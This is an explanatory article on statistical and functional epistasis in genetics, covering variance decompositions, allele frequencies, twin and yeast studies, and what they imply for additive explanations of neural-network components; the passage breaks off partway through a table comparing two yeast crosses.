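# Statistical and functional epistasis in genetics, and what they show about additive explanations of neural networks

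## What are statistical and functional epistasis, and what do they have to do with neural networks?

Epistasis means interaction between genes, and geneticists use the word in two senses. *Functional epistasis* means that the effect of one genetic change depends on which other variants the individual carries. *Statistical epistasis* is the part of the genetic variation in a population that remains after the best fit by effects of single genes. A population can show almost no statistical epistasis in a trait that depends entirely on genes working together. The distinction matters for neural networks because researchers often explain a network's output as a sum of contributions from its inputs or internal parts. When such a sum fits well, they face the question geneticists have debated for decades of how much they can infer from the fit about the underlying mechanism.

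Genes switch one another on and off, the proteins they encode join into complexes, and one enzyme's product is often the next enzyme's raw material. Hansen (2013), in *Why Epistasis Is Important for Selection and Adaptation*, points to accumulating evidence that a gene's effect on a trait depends on the rest of the genome. Yet models that add up the effects of genes do well. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, surveyed estimates from laboratory animals, livestock and human twins, and found that additive effects typically accounted for more than half of the genetic variation in a trait, and often for nearly all of it. According to the newsletter essay *Beneath the surface of the sum*, direct searches for interacting genes "hardly identify anything at all". A table of four numbers is enough to show how genes can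 interact while additive models still do well.

### Two loci and one trait

A *locus* is a position in the genome, and an *allele* is one of the variants found there. In sweet peas, a cross between two white-flowered plants can give purple-flowered offspring. The purple pigment takes two steps to make, each step needs its own enzyme, and each white parent lacks a different one. We write A for a working allele at the first enzyme's locus and a for a broken one, and B and b likewise for the second enzyme. Real sweet peas carry two copies of each gene, but we assume one copy to keep the arithmetic short.

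The *genotypic value* of a combination of alleles is the average trait value of the individuals that have it. If a plant with both enzymes makes one unit of pigment, the genotypic values are:

| | b | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | 0 | 1 |

Start from a plant with neither enzyme. Changing a to A does nothing, and neither does changing b to B. Making both changes adds one unit. The *interaction term* is the joint effect of two changes minus the sum of their separate effects, here 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. Writing G for a genotypic value, the general formula for a table of this kind is

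interaction = G(AB) − G(Ab) − G(aB) + G(ab).

If the result is zero, each allele has the same effect regardless of the other locus, and the table is additive. Otherwise, there is functional epistasis. The formula uses only the four trait values, not the number of plants with each combination. Functional epistasis is therefore a property of the table alone or, as Hansen puts it, of the map from genotype to phenotype, and does not depend on the variation in a population.

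### The same table in three populations

In a field of such plants, the *allele frequency* p is the share of gene copies at the first locus that are A, and q is the share at the second locus that are B. Suppose that plants with A are no more and no less likely than others to carry B. The field then has no *linkage disequilibrium*, which is a correlation between alleles at different loci.

A adds one unit of pigment in plants with B and nothing in plants with b. Since a share q of the plants have B, A adds q units of pigment on average. This is the *average effect* of the allele, the slope of the trait on the number of copies of A, averaged over the genetic backgrounds in the population. By the same reasoning, the average effect of B is p.

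Let x be 1 for a plant with A and 0 for a plant with a, and let y record B and b in the same way. The pigment in a plant is then the product xy, and ordinary algebra gives

xy = pq + q(x − p) + p(y − q) + (x − p)(y − q).

The term pq is the population mean. Each of the next two terms is the contribution of one locus, calculated from its average effect. Together with the mean, they make up the best additive fit. The last term is the statistical epistasis, which is the remainder after that fit.

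To measure how much each part matters, geneticists use *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. The total genetic variance V_G splits here into an additive part V_A and an epistatic part V_I:

V_A = p(1 − p)q² + q(1 − q)p²

V_I = p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

The *additive share* is V_A/V_G. For three fields in which A and B are equally common, the results are:

| Frequency of A and of B | V_A | V_I | Additive share |
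|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |

The chemistry is identical in all three fields. In the field where nine plants in ten have the second enzyme, a working first enzyme nearly always produces pigment, so the gene for the first enzyme appears to have a steady effect of its own. A geneticist who saw only that field would find that 95% of the trait's genetic variance is additive, although neither gene can colour a flower without the other. If every plant carried B, V_I would be zero, but the table of genotypic values would not change.

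Statistical epistasis depends on both the table and the allele frequencies. *Beneath the surface of the sum* illustrates this with organisms that carry two copies of each gene and a trait equal to the number of copies of an allele at one locus times the number at another. The share of genetic variance that an additive model captures is 4p/(1 + 3p), where p is the allele frequency, so it rises from 17% at a frequency of 0.05 to 80% at 0.5. This share varies differently with frequency for other tables, and the large additive shares often found in natural populations need a separate explanation.

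In the pigment example, all of V_A comes from a table in which the genes have an effect only through their interaction. Plant and animal breeders have to account for this when they calculate an individual's value as a parent. *Genomic selection strategies and their potential to maintain rare alleles*, a 2026 assessment of long-term breeding, notes that functional epistasis contributes to the additive and dominance components of variance as well as the epistatic one. *Dominance* arises when organisms have two copies of a gene and an individual with one copy of each allele does not fall halfway between the two pure types. It adds another part to the genetic variance, V_D.

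Individuals also differ because of their environments, so the total variance in a trait includes environmental variance as well as V_G. *Narrow-sense heritability* is V_A divided by this total, and *broad-sense heritability* is V_G divided by it. A trait can therefore have a low heritability and a high additive share, if the environment causes most of the differences between individuals and nearly all the genetic variance is additive.

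### How one word came to have two meanings

The British geneticist William Bateson coined "epistasis", meaning "standing upon", for cases where one locus masks the effects of alleles at another. A mouse with the factors for both grey and black fur is grey, so he called grey epistatic to black. His sense of the word was narrower than either modern one. *The Language of Gene Interaction* (Phillips, 1998) traces the word to 1908 and its clearest statement to 1909. Bateson and R. C. Punnett had already found gene interaction in chickens, where one type of comb appeared only in the rare birds with recessive alleles at both of two loci.

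Ronald Fisher, the statistician who founded quantitative genetics, shifted the focus from individual crosses to populations. In *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918), he asked how strongly relatives should resemble one another if many genes affect a trait such as height. He began with dominance at one locus. He replaced the trait values of the three genotypes with three evenly spaced values, choosing the spacing that minimized the squared error across the population. This split the trait values into an additive part, which produces the resemblance between relatives, and a residue, which he likened to "an arbitrary error introduced into the measurements". The combined effects of different loci could depart from addition in a similar way, and he called this departure "epistacy".

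Treating the residue as error made sense for Fisher's purpose. In the same paper, he introduced the term "variance" and warned that loose talk of a "percentage of causation" would obscure "the essential distinction between the individual and the population". The 95% in the pigment table, for example, describes the differences among plants in one field. It doesn't mean that any single plant makes 95% of its pigment additively.

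"Epistacy" soon became "epistasis", which now had two meanings. According to Phillips, this caused little confusion for decades, because the geneticists who ordered genes into pathways rarely interacted with those who analysed variance. In 1954, C. Clark Cockerham and Oscar Kempthorne subdivided Fisher's residue by which effects, additive or dominance, combine across loci. In 1995, James Cheverud and Eric Routman named the property of the table "physiological epistasis" to distinguish it from statistical epistasis. Later authors, including Hansen, preferred "functional", and others used "biological".

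Geneticists still use these terms inconsistently. Some reserve "functional epistasis" for molecular interactions between proteins, whether the proteins bind to one another or only work in the same pathway, and use "compositional epistasis" for the dependence of an allele's effect on a fixed genetic background. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a 2015 study of the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, attributes part of a continuing dispute to the use of "additive", "dominance" and "epistatic" for both what genes do and components of variance. Phillips had a more basic reservation about the new term, which was that a model built from the values of particular genotypes is still an abstraction and brings us little closer to the physiology. The pigment table, for example, shows that two genes interact but not how, because it would look the same if the two proteins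 worked as halves of a single enzyme.

### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a text, called the *prompt*, and gives a score to each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). The numbers a network computes along the way are its *activations*. For every token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an *MLP layer*, a small network that works on each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it. A *component* is any part that a researcher can change on its own, such as one head or one MLP layer.

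The final contents of the stream are therefore the sum of the starting values and everything the components added. But what a later component adds depends on what earlier ones have already added, so this sum alone does not make the network additive in the way a table of genotypic values can be. Whether networks are nonetheless "mostly linear" is an empirical question.

Researchers study these parts with a few standard tools. A *linear probe* is a linear model trained to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a verb, from the network's activations. An *attribution* is a score for an input's or component's share of an output. *Ablation* replaces a component's activation with a fixed value, often zero, and measures the change in output. *Activation patching* does the same with the value the component had on another input.

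### The correspondence

The genetic quantities carry over as follows. A *feature* here means a property of the input that the network represents in its activations.

| Genetics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Allele at a locus | Value of an input, a feature or a component |
| Trait | Output, such as the score of one token |
| Table of genotypic values | Output for every combination of those values |
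| Population | Distribution of prompts |
| Average effect | Average change in output when one value changes, over those prompts |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Correlation between inputs, features or components across prompts |
| Additive share | Fraction of output variance that a sum of single effects captures |

In an ablation experiment, "intact" and "ablated" play the part of the two alleles.

Suppose a model raises the score of "Paris" only when two features are both present, one for France and one for capital cities. This is the same pattern as in the pigment table. If the features occur independently and each is present in nine prompts out of ten, a sum of two separate effects captures 95% of the variance in the score. If each is present in only one prompt out of ten, the sum captures 18%, even though the network hasn't changed.

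Machine-learning researchers had their own definition of interaction. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), a set of variables interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one variable in the set. For example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) has an interaction between x₁ and x₂ and another among x₂, x₃ and x₄. Despite the word "statistical" in the title, the definition depends on the function and not on how often each input occurs, so its counterpart in genetics is functional epistasis.

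Interactions also turn up when researchers disable parts of a network. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, suppressed rows of weights in the MLP layers of text and DNA models and measured how much worse the models did at their training task. In DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA, they found a pair of rows whose joint effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects, meaning the interaction term was positive. This interaction is between weights, so it doesn't matter here that the model processes DNA. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that such interaction terms are probably widespread in activation patching, and that researchers have so far implicitly assumed they could explain components as separate modules.

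The correspondence is mathematical, not biological. Heads and MLP layers do not recombine or pass to offspring, so V_A cannot be used to predict a response to selection, which is what made it valuable to breeders. Geneticists mostly study existing populations, but a researcher who tests a network chooses the prompts, and the additive share depends on that choice. The words in a prompt are also strongly correlated, whereas alleles on different chromosomes in a large, randomly mating population are close to independent. When inputs are correlated, a best additive fit still exists, but its variance can no longer be divided among them in a unique way.

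## Why does an additive model capture most of the variance when genes interact?

In the pigment example, the additive share rose from 18% to 95% as the alleles became more common, while the genotypic values stayed the same. Any explanation of the large additive shares in natural populations therefore has to include the allele frequencies typical there. It also has to include how the additive model is fitted. The fit minimizes squared error over individuals, so each genotype counts in proportion to how many individuals have it, and a large error on a rare genotype makes little difference.

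### The additive fit at one locus

An organism with two copies of each gene can have genotype CC, Cc or cc at a locus with alleles C and c. The usual notation gives these genotypes the values +a, d and −a. If d is zero, each copy of C adds a to the trait. If d equals a, one copy of C has the same effect as two, and C is completely dominant. If C has frequency p and individuals mate at random, the three genotypes have frequencies p², 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)².

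Now draw the least-squares line of trait value against n, the number of copies of C. Its slope is the covariance of the trait with n (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the variance of n. The mean of n is 2p and its variance is 2p(1 − p). The mean of the trait is a(2p − 1) + 2p(1 − p)d, and the mean of n times the trait is 2p²a + 2p(1 − p)d. The covariance is the second of these minus 2p times the first, which simplifies to 2p(1 − p)[a + d(1 − 2p)]. Dividing by the variance of n gives

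average effect = a + d(1 − 2p).

The variance along the line is the squared slope times the variance of n, and the variance around the line comes from dominance:

V_A = 2p(1 − p)[a + d(1 − 2p)]²

V_D = [2p(1 − p)d]²

Textbooks usually write q for 1 − p for a single locus. The average effect is then a + d(q − p), with V_A = 2pq[a + d(q − p)]² and V_D = (2pqd)².

V_A and V_D add up to V_G because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the fitted values. If they were correlated, a different slope would reduce the error further. Álvarez-Castro and Crujeiras (2019), in *Orthogonal Decomposition of the Genetic Variance for Epistatic Traits Under Linkage Disequilibrium*, extend the procedure to any number of loci with a series of regressions, each weighted by genotype frequencies. They subtract the mean, fit the additive effects to what remains, fit dominance to what is left after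 that, and count the rest as epistasis. Because the additive effects are fitted first, V_A includes everything a straight line can account for, whatever produced it. For instance, the dominance term d is part of the average effect, so it contributes to both V_A and V_D.

With complete dominance, the additive share is 95% when C has a frequency of 0.1, 67% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.9. When C is rare, almost every individual is Cc or cc, and a straight line fits two points exactly. When C is common, almost every individual is CC or Cc, and these have the same trait value. Nearly all the variation then comes from the rare cc individuals, which lie far from the line. The percentages match those for the pigment table because a recessive trait follows the same logic, appearing only when both of an individual's gene copies are c.

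The total variance also depends on the frequency of C. It is 0.62a² when C has a frequency of 0.1 but only 0.04a² at 0.9, because so few individuals are cc. If a trait depends on two such loci, one at each frequency, their additive shares average 56%, but the additive share for the whole trait is 90% because the locus with the higher share supplies most of the variance.

### Two loci with effects that reverse

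Dominance is an interaction between two copies of the same gene. For interaction between loci, Hill and colleagues analysed a model in which neither allele at either locus is consistently the one that raises the trait:

| | bb | Bb | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cc** | 2a | a | 0 |
| **Cc** | a | a | a |
| **CC** | 0 | a | 2a |

Each copy of B adds *a* in CC individuals, subtracts *a* in cc individuals and has no effect in Cc individuals. If C has frequency *q*, the average effect of B is *a*[*q*² − (1 − *q*)²], or *a*(2*q* − 1). This average is zero when C and c are equally common, because the increases and decreases cancel.

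Geneticists call this an *additive-by-additive* interaction, because it multiplies two effects that are each linear in the number of allele copies, and they write V_AA for the variance it produces. The formulas are simplest in terms of *heterozygosity*, the proportion of individuals with two different alleles at a locus. With frequencies p for B and q for C, the heterozygosities are H_p = 2p(1 − p) and H_q = 2q(1 − q), and

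V_A = a²(H_p + H_q − 4H_pH_q)

V_AA = a²H_pH_q

When B and C have the same frequency, the results are:

| Frequency of B and of C | Additive share | V_G, in units of a² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

When allele frequencies are 0.5, an additive model assigns no effect to either locus, although the two loci together determine the trait. The model captures most of the variance when the frequencies are 0.1, even though the genes interact in the same way.

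### Which allele frequencies are typical?

A new mutation starts as a single copy. If selection does not act on it, its frequency changes only through *genetic drift*, the effect of chance differences in how many offspring individuals leave. Most new mutations soon disappear, and few reach intermediate frequencies. Once mutation and drift balance, the number of loci at which the mutant allele has frequency p is proportional to 1/p. The mutant allele may raise or lower the trait, so for the frequency p of the trait-raising allele we add the two cases, which gives 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/[p(1 − p)]. This distribution is U-shaped, with most loci near 0 or 1. In a population of 1,000 individuals, the rarer allele has a frequency below 0.1 at about 71% of the loci that vary, and only about 5% have frequencies between 0.4 and 0.6.

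Hill and colleagues calculated the additive share for several kinds of gene action, averaging V_A and V_G separately over this distribution before dividing V_A by V_G. For comparison, they also used a uniform distribution and an allele frequency of 0.5 at every locus, as in a cross between two inbred lines.

| Gene action | All at 0.5 | Uniform | U-shaped, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dominance | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
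| Only the heterozygote differs (a = 0) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Additive-by-additive | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Complementary, two loci | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Duplicate, two loci | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Duplicate, 100 loci | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Complementary genes follow the pigment pattern with two copies of each gene, so the trait appears if an individual has at least one working copy at each locus. With duplicate genes, one working copy at any locus is enough.

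It's tempting to explain the last column simply by saying that most alleles are rare or nearly universal. But loci with rare alleles also contribute little variance each. At a purely additive locus the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which exactly cancels the U shape, so every frequency interval of the same width contributes the same amount in total. The crowding at the ends matters more for interactions between loci, because V_AA depends on the product of two heterozygosities. The expected heterozygosity of a locus is 1/3 under the uniform distribution and roughly 1/K under the U-shaped one, where K is the natural logarithm of 2N. For a population of 1,000, that is 0.13. The expected V_AA is then a²/K², while V_A starts from two single heterozygosities, 2a²/K, and loses 4a²/K². The additive share is

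(2 − 4/K)/(2 − 3/K),

which approaches 1 as the population grows. The approach is slow, because K grows only with the logarithm of N. The share is 0.87 for 100 individuals, 0.92 for 1,000 and 0.96 for a million.

Hill and colleagues summarize their results with the general rule that the frequencies that make the additive share small also make V_G small, so they contribute little to the total. Complete dominance fits this rule well. The additive-by-additive model fits it less well because V_G is still 0.25a², half its maximum, when both frequencies are 0.5. The rarity of intermediate frequencies at both loci matters more in that model. Under the U-shaped distribution for 1,000 individuals, both frequencies lie between 0.4 and 0.6 in only about one pair of loci in 350, compared with one in 25 under the uniform distribution.

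Tables built from biochemistry give similar results. Hill and colleagues used a standard model of a metabolic pathway, in which the rate of production is proportional to 1/Σ(1/E), where E is each enzyme's activity. They let two of ten enzymes vary. In one case, the mutant forms had 10% and 1% of normal activity, and a double mutant's pathway ran at 9% of the normal rate. The additive share of the variance was 72% with all frequencies at 0.5 and 84% under the U-shaped distribution for 1,000 individuals. With the milder mutants they tried, the share was 87% or 88%.

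They also took three tables of genotypic values from published crosses, chosen as extreme examples of epistasis. The additive shares were 5%, 11% and 0% at an allele frequency of 0.5, and 78%, 85% and 42% under the U-shaped distribution. The third table combined dominance at both loci, with the highest values in individuals heterozygous at exactly one locus.

### Exclusive-or and AND

An additive model can capture most of the variance and still be badly wrong about a rare combination of inputs. Two independent on/off inputs, each on with probability p, are enough to show this. They could be alleles in an organism with one copy of each gene, or features present in some of a network's prompts.

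An *exclusive-or* output is 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. With x and y as the inputs, it equals x + y − 2xy. Turning x on raises the output by 1 when y is off and lowers it by 1 when y is on, so the average effect of x is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Hence

V_A = 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

V_I = 4p²(1 − p)²

additive share = (1 − 2p)²/[1 − 2p(1 − p)].

The additive model's share of the variance is zero at p = 0.5, where the best additive fit is a constant. At p = 0.05, the share is 0.895 and the best additive fit is 0.005 + 0.9x + 0.9y.

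An AND output is 1 only if both inputs are on, as in the pigment table. Its additive share is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.095 at p = 0.05, and the best additive fit is −0.0025 + 0.05x + 0.05y. At that frequency the outputs and fits are:

| Inputs on | Share of cases | Exclusive-or | Its best fit | AND | Its best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.0025 |
| One | 9.5% | 1 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.0475 |
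| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 1.805 | 1 | 0.0975 |

For exclusive-or, the fit predicts about 1.8 when both inputs are on, because it adds the effects each input has alone, but the actual output is 0. Only one case in 400 has both inputs on, yet these cases account for 90% of the remaining squared error. A researcher who judged the fit by the variance it captures would rate it highly and be wrong about the one combination that distinguishes exclusive-or from addition.

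The additive fit for AND also misses the rare combination, but here it captures only a small share of the variance. The output is 0 in the other 99.75% of cases, so they contain no variation to capture. The total variance is therefore only 0.0025, compared with 0.086 for exclusive-or.

Both results follow from which input combinations the additive model's three constants can fit. When both inputs are rare, nearly all cases have neither input on, only the first on, or only the second on. The model can match the outputs for these three combinations exactly. It therefore captures nearly all the variance as p approaches zero, provided that at least one input has some effect on its own. If neither does, all the variance comes from cases with both inputs on. Hill and colleagues write that when an allele is rare, its average effect accounts for essentially all the differences in genotypic value.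 That holds for exclusive-or but fails for AND, where neither input has an effect alone, and for a rare recessive allele, where a single copy has no effect.

### When rare alleles are mostly of one kind

The calculations from the U-shaped distribution give high additive shares, even though they include recessive alleles and AND-like interactions, because the distribution is symmetric. In the model, an interaction between two rare alleles is as likely as one between two common alleles. An AND whose inputs both have frequency 0.05 has an additive share of 9.5%, while one whose inputs both have frequency 0.95 has a share of 97%. The second has 35 times the variance, so the additive share for the sum of the two outputs is 95%. If every input had frequency 0.05, the share would be 9.5% however many such ANDs were summed. Hill and colleagues state that their result requires an allele's frequency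 not to depend on whether it is the dominant one or on its role in an interaction. The features in a set of prompts need not meet this condition.

Selection can violate the condition in populations too, since it keeps harmful alleles rare. Hill and colleagues followed mutations that affected both a trait and survival or reproduction, from when they appeared until they were lost or had spread to everyone. In a population of 100, with a disadvantage of 5%, the additive share was 97% for harmful dominant mutations and 44% for harmful recessive ones. The recessive mutations contributed about a third as much variance as the dominant ones. Hill and colleagues concluded that a trait affected by a mixture of mutations would probably have an additive share well above half.

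Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, asked which genetic variance can persist under selection and reached a very different conclusion. They found that some patterns of epistasis maintain a little additive variance, but that most of the variance that persists is non-additive. This may be because selection on a trait changes an allele's frequency in proportion to its average effect, so it tends to remove variation at loci with large average effects. Variation can last longer where the average effects are close to zero, as in the additive-by-additive model at allele frequencies of 0.5. Hill and colleagues' calculation instead assumes a steady supply of new mutations, most of which never last long. Measured variance components provide some evidence on the balance between new and persistent variation.

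A reduction in population size can also turn epistatic variance into additive variance. Let F be the proportion of heterozygosity that a population loses when few individuals reproduce. For the additive-by-additive model, Hill and colleagues give the new additive share as

(V_A + 4F·V_AA)/(V_A + V_AA + 3F·V_AA),

with V_A and V_AA taking their values from before the reduction. If both loci start at a frequency of 0.5, V_A is zero and the share becomes 4F/(1 + 3F). Losing a quarter of the heterozygosity raises it from 0 to 57%. Drift moves the frequencies away from 0.5, so B no longer meets CC and cc backgrounds equally often and acquires an average effect.

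### What changes with many loci

A trait with n loci has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is nearly half a million pairs for a thousand loci. Mäki-Tanila and Hill (2014) showed in *Influence of Gene Interaction on Complex Trait Variation with Multilocus Models* that the interactions need not overwhelm the single effects as the number of loci grows, because every interaction that involves a locus also contributes to that locus's average effect, and through it to the additive variance, V_A.

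Suppose each copy of the increasing allele at locus i adds a_i in an individual that has none of the other increasing alleles. Write [aa]_ij for the extra effect of each combination of a copy at locus i with a copy at locus j. The average individual has 2p_j copies at locus j, so with three loci and no three-way interaction,

average effect at locus 1 = a_1 + 2p_2[aa]_12 + 2p_3[aa]_13.

*Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* (Smith, Darnell and colleagues, 2024) applies the same relationship to genome-wide association studies. These studies estimate the effect of one variant at a time, and each estimate includes part of the effect of that variant's interactions.

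With more loci, more interactions enter each average effect, and V_A depends on the square of that effect. Mäki-Tanila and Hill count the terms in their conference paper *Contribution of gene-gene interaction to genetic variation and its utilisation by selection*. For a trait with three loci and a three-way interaction, V_A contains 48 terms, the variance from pairs 12, and the variance from the triple one. They add that the variance from pairs depends on products of two heterozygosities, and the variance from triples on products of three, which makes both smaller still.

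Interactions leave the most epistatic variance when they oppose the single effects, because the two then cancel in the average effect. Suppose that all frequencies are 0.5, every single effect is a and every pairwise interaction is −a. With two loci, the average effect is a − a = 0 and the additive share is zero. (This is the additive-by-additive table with its high and low values exchanged.) With n loci, the average effect is −(n − 2)a, and the shares are:

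| Loci | Average effect of each | Additive share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | −a | 67% |
| 4 | −2a | 84% |
| 10 | −8a | 97% |

The additive share rises because the interactions, which had cancelled the single effects, now far outweigh them. With ten loci, each allele lowers the trait on average, even though it would raise the trait in an individual with none of the others. Almost all of this additive variance comes from interactions.

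The additive share grows with the number of loci only if the interactions mostly have the same sign. If they are as often positive as negative, they partly cancel within each average effect, and V_A and V_AA grow at the same rate. For a trait with no single effects and the same allele frequency p at every locus, the expected additive share is then about 4p/(1 + 3p), as it is for one pair, however many loci there are. The simulations in *Beneath the surface of the sum* fit this well. Every pair of variants interacted, with a random positive or negative effect, and the number of variants made little difference as long as it was reasonably large. An additive model recovered more than 80% of the genetic variance when allele frequencies covered the full range, but less than half when all of them were below 0.2.

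### Backup genes and thresholds

Duplicate genes are an exception even under the U-shaped distribution. If one working copy at any of L loci is enough, a locus matters only in individuals with no working copy at any of the other L − 1. With all frequencies at 0.5, the additive share is

2L/(2^(2L) − 1),

which is 67% for one locus, 27% for two and about 1% for five. The U-shaped distribution raises the figure for two loci to 75% in a population of 1,000, but with 100 loci the share is close to zero under all the distributions that Hill and colleagues considered. The total variance also vanishes, because nearly every individual has at least one working copy somewhere.

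Hill and colleagues argue that a model in which many genes back each other up cannot describe most complex traits. If it did, siblings would hardly resemble each other more than unrelated individuals do. Breeders also find that traits respond roughly linearly to artificial selection and decline roughly linearly as inbreeding increases, and neither pattern fits a trait with many backups. These observations rule out extensive redundancy as the main source of variation in those traits, but backup genes could still exist, because they cause little observable variation.

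Thresholds can also lower the additive share. In a *threshold model*, many small genetic and environmental effects add up to a hidden total, and an individual has the trait if the total exceeds some value. Mäki-Tanila and Hill calculated the additive share of the genetic variance in the visible trait, with many loci and all allele frequencies at 0.5:

| Heritability of the hidden total | 30% of individuals have the trait | 5% have it |
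|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 33% |

When heritability is low, environmental differences strongly affect who crosses the threshold, so an individual's chance of having the trait rises gradually with the hidden total. When heritability is high, genotype nearly determines which side of the threshold an individual falls on, and a straight line fits the step poorly. The line fits even worse for a rare trait, because most individuals lie well below the threshold, where small genetic differences have no visible effect. Mäki-Tanila and Hill also tried a smoother curve, with the visible trait an exponential function of the hidden total. The additive share was at least 90% in all the cases they tabulated.

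### Correlated loci

The calculations so far assume that loci are independent. Linkage disequilibrium changes how often each combination occurs, and an interaction can disappear from the variance if the combinations that would reveal it are missing. If two inputs to an AND always appear together, the output equals either input and the additive share is 100%. A weaker correlation can also have a large effect. When both inputs have a frequency of 0.05, the share is 9.5% if they are independent and 66% if half the occurrences of each also include the other.

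Hill and colleagues give an example from the additive-by-additive model. If B always occurs with c on the same chromosome, and b with C, the only possible genotypes are BBcc, bbCC and the double heterozygote. The first two have the value 0 and the third has the value a. The two interacting loci then look like a single locus at which only the heterozygote differs, and the epistatic variance becomes additive and dominance variance.

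How to divide the variance is less clear when loci are correlated. Hill and Mäki-Tanila (2015), in *Expected influence of linkage disequilibrium on genetic variance*, hold that no simple division into additive, dominance and epistatic parts is possible. They used the resemblance between close relatives to separate additive from non-additive variance, and found that linkage disequilibrium generally increased the non-additive part slightly. Álvarez-Castro and Crujeiras disagree that the division is impossible, since their series of regressions always produces parts that add up to V_G. Their method settles the total for each part, but it does so by fitting the additive effects first and assigning them any variance that the later terms could also explain.

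*Significance of linkage disequilibrium and epistasis on genetic variances* (Viana and Garcia, 2022) simulated populations in which the correlations were initially positive, meaning that alleles with similar effects tended to occur together. Ten generations of random mating weakened these correlations and reduced V_A by between 28% and 70%, while the epistatic variances fell by at most 13%. The epistatic share therefore rose as the correlations weakened. Additive variance was still the largest component in every condition except a highly inbred population in which every gene belonged to a duplicate pair.

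V_A can exceed V_G when the additive and non-additive parts are correlated and their variances are calculated separately rather than in sequence. *Efficiency under epistasis of haplotype-based genomic selection for pure line breeding*, another simulation study, reports additive variances between 42% and 142% of the genetic variance in the second generation of a cross. In some cases the additive and non-additive parts were negatively correlated, so they partly cancelled and the total variance was smaller than the additive variance alone.

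## How much interaction variance do real traits show?

Geneticists infer additive variance (V_A) and epistatic variance (V_I) from how closely individuals resemble one another, because they can't observe either directly. Nearly all their methods estimate V_A more precisely than V_I, so a low estimate of V_I may mean that there is little epistatic variance or that the study had too little power to detect it.

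### Twins and other relatives

Identical twins share all their genes, so they share the effects of every combination of alleles. Fraternal twins share half of the additive variance on average. They share the effect of a two-locus combination only if they match at both loci, so they share a quarter of V_AA (½ × ½). They also share a quarter of V_D. Let r_MZ and r_DZ be the trait correlations for identical and fraternal pairs, and let C be the variance due to the environment that twins have in common. With all variances as fractions of the total,

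r_MZ = V_A + V_D + V_AA + C

r_DZ = V_A/2 + V_D/4 + V_AA/4 + C

r_MZ − 2r_DZ = (V_D + V_AA)/2 − C.

Non-additive variance pushes the ratio of the identical-twin correlation to the fraternal one above two, and a shared environment pushes it below two. Interactions among three or more loci raise the ratio further, because fraternal twins share even less of the effects of these interactions.

Hill and colleagues collected identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations for 86 traits from one Australian group's published twin studies, each with more than 100 pairs of either type. Nearly half the traits were clinical measurements, such as blood pressure and height. On average, the identical-twin correlation was about twice the fraternal one. For the clinical measurements, with opposite-sex pairs left out, it was clearly less than twice the fraternal one. The average is more informative than any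 single trait's result, because with 100 pairs of each type, r_MZ − 2r_DZ has a standard error of about 0.2.

The difference is also zero if C equals half the non-additive variance. Hill and colleagues thought such effects were unlikely to cancel exactly, but for an individual trait the ambiguity can be large. *Beneath the surface of the sum* uses the example of school performance, which has a correlation of 0.86 in identical twins and 0.49 in fraternal twins. The usual twin model, which assumes no interactions, estimates 74% additive variance and 12% shared environment from these correlations. A trait with 20% additive variance, 35% pairwise epistasis and 30% shared environment would produce almost the same correlations.

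Livestock data put a firmer limit on interaction variance. Half-siblings share V_A/4 + V_AA/16, so breeders who multiply their covariance by four get V_A + V_AA/4. If all the variation in a trait came from pairwise interactions, the resulting heritability would be only 25%. Hill and colleagues report typical values of about 50% for traits such as carcass fatness and egg weight. At that level, V_A must be at least a third of the total variance, even if pairwise epistasis makes up all the rest. In fruit flies, they compared the heritability of bristle number with the correlation between bristle counts on different body segments, which estimates V_G as a fraction of the total. The additive share of the genetic variance was about 80%.

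### Crosses between yeast strains

Yeast allows more direct tests because researchers can grow many copies of the same genotype. Differences between copies must come from the environment or measurement error, while repeatable differences between strains are mostly genetic. The strains in these experiments also have one copy of each gene, so there is no dominance.

In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015) measured 20 growth traits in 4,390 offspring of a laboratory yeast strain and a vineyard strain. They estimated interaction variance by comparing how much DNA the offspring shared with how similar their traits were. Two offspring that share a fraction s of their variants share roughly s² of their pairs of variants, so additive variance makes them more alike in proportion to s, and pairwise interactions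 in proportion to s². In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) instead crossed eight strains from around the world, so that each descendant inherited a mix of DNA from all eight.

| | Bloom and colleagues | Cromie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 2 | 8 |
| Strains measured | 4,390 | 9,344 |
| Growth traits | 20 | 10 |
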